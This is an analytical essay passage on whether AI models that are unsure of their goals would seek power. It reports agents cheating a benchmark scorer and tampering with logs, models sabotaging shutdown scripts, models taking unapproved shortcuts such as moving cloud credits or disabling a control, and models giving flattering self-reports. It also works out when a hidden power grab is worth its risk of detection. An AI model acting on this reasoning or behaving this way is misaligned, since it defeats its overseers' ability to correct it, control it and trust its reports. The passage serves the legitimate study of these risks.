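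Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately took part in the exchanges, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

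In this real case, agents sought access they were not supposed to have in order to resolve uncertainty about how a task was scored, which differs from uncertainty about their own goal. An agent that wants to pass a test but doesn't know what the scorer checks is like the robot that wants to repair a machine but doesn't know which room it is in. When it finds out, it learns how to achieve a goal it already has, whereas an agent that is unsure of its goal would learn what that goal is.

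The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Suppose an agent has credence p that its goal is to pass the test and 1 − p that its goal is to solve the problem. Achieving its goal is worth 1 in either case. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and success satisfies both goals, so the attempt is worth s. A cheat that is certain to fool the scorer satisfies only the first goal, so it is worth p. The agent should cheat if p is greater than s. If the problem is hard enough, even an agent that thinks its goal is probably to solve the problem will cheat.

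The attempts to deceive the scorer count against the explanation that the agents studied it to find out what its designers wanted, because altered logs contain no evidence about that. The agents' behaviour fits better with a fairly settled aim of getting a passing score, at least for the duration of the task.

The incident supports the premise in Cohen and colleagues' argument that capable agents will form hypotheses about how people score them and go to great lengths to test those hypotheses. It provides no evidence that such agents would go on to secure a signal indefinitely. It also doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, since an agent can try to pass the test it faces without valuing reward in general. Even the motive is somewhat uncertain, because noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. METR has called for investigations of serious incidents to examine what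 motivated the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

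## Language models that may not know what they want

Language models learn to predict text and then get further training as assistants. Nobody can extract a list of candidate goals from such a model, but the model could be unsure what its training made it value, and it could reason about this in words. According to one argument, this doubt would lead it to seek power. Experiments so far have tested some of the argument's premises, but not the argument itself.

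### A bet on having a long-term goal

People often gather money or influence before they know what they want it for. They may also resist attempts to change their values without being able to say what those values are. Similarly, a language model could be unsure what it values but expect freedom and resources to be useful whatever its values turn out to be. If it expects to work out its values later, it is seeking power for its option value.

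A model might instead want power for its own sake, or its reasons might be too hazy to classify. Both are weaker grounds for predicting power-seeking, because they require training to have produced a specific desire for power, whereas the option-value argument applies to many goals. The comparison with people also needs care, because we don't know whether models share whatever makes people behave this way.

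The online essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently and behaves egregiously in some situations. The AI is unknowingly misaligned if human overseers can predict this behaviour, and the goals behind it, more confidently than the AI can. For example, an AI might try to take over only once it notices that it could, without knowing beforehand that it would. It might not be able to predict this from its past behaviour, because copies of a model may share no memory, and cheating on a task is weak evidence that an AI would seize power.

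The essay argues that an AI unsure of what it wants could still scheme, provided it has some credence that it has a goal reaching beyond its current training episode. If it has such a goal, being deployed and gaining power would be very useful. If it doesn't, either nothing it does matters much or doing well in training is good anyway. The essay compares this to a person who isn't sure whether she will want children and freezes her eggs in case she does.

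During training, a model that wants to be deployed so that it can gain power will try to do its tasks well, and so will a model that only wants to do them well. A model unsure which of these goals it has gives up almost nothing by acting on the first, so even a very small credence in a long-term goal could be enough to motivate it. For the same reason, overseers couldn't tell from its behaviour which goal it was acting on.

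### When overseers might notice

Later steps, such as taking resources without permission, carry a risk of detection. To see how much this matters, suppose the model has credence p in a long-term goal, which has a 20% chance of success if the model behaves normally. An attempt to gain power raises this chance by g if overseers don't notice, and lowers it to zero if they do. Under the model's other candidate goals, only its current task matters, and it fails the task if overseers catch it. Let completing the task and achieving the long-term goal each be worth 1. If the risk of detection is d, the attempt is worthwhile when

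$$p\,\big[(1-d)\,g-0.2\,d\big]>(1-p)\,d$$

The table shows how high p has to be.

| Risk of detection | Gain of 80 points | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 9% | 56% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 59% | never worthwhile |
| 50% | 62.5% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

The bet looks best when one hidden act could nearly guarantee success. Most tasks that people give language models today offer no such opportunity. If a hidden act would raise the chance of success by one percentage point, even a model certain of its long-term goal should behave normally when the risk of detection is above about 5%.

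These thresholds depend on how much the long-term goal is worth relative to the task. If achieving the long-term goal were worth 100 times as much as completing the task, a credence of 1.6% would justify a 50% risk for the largest gain. But the cells marked "never worthwhile" would not change, because in those cases the attempt is bad even for the long-term goal.

A footnote in the essay suggests that an AI that knows its misaligned goal may pursue power more aggressively than one that only suspects it. This is true of the model in the example, which accepts a detection risk of up to 0.8p for the largest gain, where p is its credence in the goal. That limit is 80% if it is certain of the goal and 8% if its credence is 10%. Telling a model about its long-term goal could therefore make it more willing to risk detection. The essay also mentions a possible benefit, which is that a model that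 knows what it wants may be easier to make a deal with.

### The 4.5% estimate

The author of *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?* guesses how likely it is that a misaligned AI in the near future would understand its goals less well than people do. This requires three things:

- The AI can't discover its values by introspection (25%).
- It can't work them out by reflecting on its past behaviour or on what it would do in future situations (30%).
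- It can't discover them by experimenting on itself, although humans can (60%).

Multiplied together, these give 4.5%. The author calls the numbers very quick guesses and thinks the probability would be higher for less capable AIs.

The product also depends on how the conditions are related. An AI that is poor at introspection may well be poor at reflection too. If the probability of the second condition given the first were 60%, the product would be 9%. The bet on power doesn't require humans to know the goal, and dropping that requirement while keeping the author's other numbers gives an estimate between 4.5% and 7.5%. The estimate also excludes a model that could discover its goal but hasn't yet, although the prospect of learning gives such a model more reason to keep its options open.

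### Systems that are not maximizers

All of this treats the model as an agent that weighs its candidate goals and maximizes expected utility. *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest*, another online essay, argues that many AIs are not like that, and that some are collections of patterns and behaviours with no coherent goals behind them. On this view, a language model's ability to play a misaligned character doesn't mean that it wants to, and it may have no preference about which of its many characters appears. A commenter on *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?* makes the related point that a model might understand its present character well and still be unable to predict the others it could turn into.

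*Scheming Is Less Rational* also argues that a system with real but unclear preferences can harm itself by trying to maximize. An agent that maximizes the wrong utility function systematically overrides what it actually prefers, while an inconsistent agent wastes some effort. The essay's example is a person who spends years at law school because they see themselves as a future lawyer, then discovers that they hate practising law.

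Suppose a system gets 1 per step in the Garden and 0 in the Workshop, but isn't sure which room it prefers. If it moves between them at random, it gets 0.5 per step on average. If it picks the room it thinks it prefers and stays there, it does better on average only if its guess is right more than half the time. That is easy with two rooms, but a system choosing among thousands of possible descriptions of its values could easily do worse by committing to one than by never committing.

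A careful maximizer averages over all its candidate preferences instead of committing to one guess, but this protects it only if its real preferences are among the candidates, with a reasonable credence and scale. Another objection in the essay is that an agent can wrongly convince itself to be risk-neutral, and then accept double-or-nothing bets until it loses everything. This is not an objection to expected utility itself, because an agent with bounded utility can decline such bets.

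The essay advises scepticism about any reasoning that begins with what a rational agent should do and ends with acquiring resources. This is less reassuring as a prediction of what models will do, because a model with no settled goals could still copy that style of reasoning from its training text, even against its own interests. The author also acknowledges that the argument serves human interests.

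### Candidate goals that include other people

Some of a model's candidate goals may also count against seizing power. *Scheming Is Less Rational* predicts that training will leave many AIs with an imperfect but real concern for honesty, cooperation or the wellbeing of others. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly argues that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't infer what the agent will do from the first goal alone.

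We can add such a concern to the bet. Suppose the model has 10% credence in the long-term goal, 40% in a goal that values only the current task, and 50% in a goal that values the task but also counts deceiving its overseers as a loss of h, whether or not they notice. With the largest gain and a 1% risk of detection, the attempt gains 0.079 from the long-term goal and loses 0.009 from the risk to the task. The model should therefore behave normally if 0.5h is more than 0.07, which means that deception is more than 14% as bad as failing the task.

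Concern for others can also be a reason to seek power. *Scheming Is Less Rational* describes a hypothetical case in which its author was created by aliens whose favourite pastime is torturing puppies. It says that if persuasion failed, the right response would be to scheme against the aliens and take over, to stop the cruelty while leaving them better off by their own standards. A model that gave some credence to a goal of this kind, and had a low opinion of its developers, could have another reason to seek power.

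### What models can report about themselves

The first premise of the bet is that a model doesn't know its own goals. Experiments on self-knowledge are relevant, but most of them study behavioral tendencies, which are simpler than long-term goals.

Some results suggest that models know quite a lot about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained on the same data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices. When asked how they choose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give randomly generated weights to the features of their options, and the models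 could then report those weights without seeing any of their own choices.

This effect takes very little training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change of its type to a model's weights, can induce a behaviour that the model then describes. But the internal representations differ between domains, which is evidence against a general capacity for self-knowledge.

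In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion about ordinary tendencies that nobody deliberately trained in. They ran nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying or abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and measured how often each of 12 models did these things in different conditions. They then asked for predictions of those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

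| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

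A model's answers about itself seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, and they are also flattering. For harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped in narrow cases, but it also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

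These findings are consistent if a model can report a disposition that training has just strongly instilled, but has no summary of how it behaves across many situations. A tendency to seize power in rare circumstances seems closer to the second case. This makes it more plausible that a model could be misaligned without knowing it than the author's 25% estimate for poor introspection might suggest, at least for current models.

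However, a model can be ignorant of its goals without being uncertain about them. On one evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B falsely predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. An agent that is wrongly certain of its goal has no reason to hedge against having another one. Blandfort and Pawar also can't fully rule out that some models had accurate self-knowledge but misreported it. Their results support the premise that models lack self-knowledge, but they don't show that any model assigns probability to several possible goals.

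### Preferences that do not motivate

Another way to look for goals is to ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, using outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The answers were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices 94% of the time.

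They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. For each task, the same model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low, and a panel of other models judged the two without knowing which was which. The version for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

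The models were able to do better work, since their work won about 77% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to make an effort. Work that would fund something harmful won only about 40% of the time against work with no sponsor, so the models did not ignore the promised consequences. But their stated preferences didn't seem to give them a reason to try harder.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in games. Preferences estimated from models' answers to direct questions mispredicted what the models did in the last round, when they had no future moves to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for preferences about the models' own monetary payoffs.

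Neither an observer nor the model itself could therefore rely on the model's stated preferences to list its candidate goals. The results also favour the view that current models are collections of patterns over the view that they are maximizers unsure of their goals. A maximizer that thought it might really want the outcomes it said it preferred should have tried at least slightly harder to bring them about, unless it didn't believe the sponsor would pay.

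### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known evidence that language models resist shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown.

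*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a larger study by Schlatter and colleagues of 13 models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. Thorstad notes that the test covers a single task in which continuing would do no significant harm.

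Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The interpretability team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as compliant only if its next step was to ask for the next problem, and so accept shutdown.

| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
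| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and accepting it means asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after the shutdown wipes it | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown only after the task is complete | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The strict measure counts attempts to save or submit finished answers as failures, which makes the 7% look worse than it is. The increase from 84% to 100% combines two changes, because the new instructions both set a priority and explained how to comply. Some of the earlier failures came from a model that did nothing because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown.

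Google DeepMind concludes that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that this environment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Many of the models may not have taken the threat seriously. In 33% of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of those with it, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

In the discussion under the report, a commenter objected that the models had still engaged in instrumental reasoning, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The investigator thinks the narrow kind is enough to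 explain the results, though the general kind remains possible.

Neither kind requires doubt about goals. The models knew they were supposed to solve maths problems and follow instructions, but they were unsure what following instructions meant when two instructions conflicted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were similarly unsure how a scorer would mark their work. A model unsure of its own goal would still be unsure after reading the clearest possible instructions.

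### Doubt about who is asking

A model may also hesitate because it can't tell whether a shutdown request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming and other computer tasks. In the main tests, each model could check a signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the models did not comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on real conversations with developers.

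In a smaller set of tests, they removed the signature check. They also hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, and the models were supposed to ignore these requests. The results below are for Terminal-Bench, the set of tasks with the highest rate of non-compliance.

| Model | Did not comply, with a check | Did not comply, without a check | Stopped for a hidden request |
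|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models complied less often when they couldn't check the request, so some of their apparent resistance is probably caution about impostors. Fable 5 is the clearest case, since it always complied on these tasks when it could check and almost never stopped for a hidden request.

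Doubt about authority doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. Some of these models said they wanted to finish their work first. Others agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing a shutdown instead of the one for accepting it, which the scoring counts as non-compliance. A model could respond in either way without being unsure of its goal, and the models that put their task first seem to have been fairly sure of theirs.

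### Tests that come closer to self-preservation

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation without a conflicting task. A model plays either an older system or a newer one and recommends whether the newer system should replace the older. It sees the same performance figures in both roles, so if it recommends keeping the older system only when playing that system, its role has affected its judgement. The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than 2% better. But a model that argued for whichever side it was playing would give the same answers, and its uncertainty would be about which system is better rather than about what it wants.

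*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. In one of them, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may only have been solving the immediate problem. Neither study tested whether models acquire resources or plan far ahead, as they would need to do to prepare for an unknown long-term goal.

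*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does include resources. It gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team without approval or disabling a control that would shut down a machine. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

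A model collecting resources for a goal it hadn't yet discovered would have some reason to take the shortcut even when the official procedure worked. The models seldom took it overall, and took it more often when they couldn't complete the task otherwise, which fits better with wanting to finish their tasks. But this is weak evidence against the bet, because the tasks offered so little power that a cautious model making the bet would usually have followed the rules too.

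### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how unsure a model is of its own goal and then measured whether it seeks power. One way to do this would be to train a goal into a model, as the work on risky choices did with a disposition, but with examples that fit two different goals equally well. Telling a model that it doesn't know its goals would not be a good test, because it might play the part of an uncertain AI from a story.

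Researchers could then tell some copies of the model which goal the training was meant to produce, promise to tell others later, and tell the rest that nobody would ever find out. Each copy could give up some reward on its present task to keep resources or avoid a shutdown, and its instructions would clearly permit either choice. If the models maximize expected utility over their candidate goals, the copies promised an answer later should give up more reward to keep their options open than the copies told that nobody would find out. If all three groups behave alike, doubt about goals probably has little influence on what the models do, at least when the stakes are as low as a safe experiment requires.
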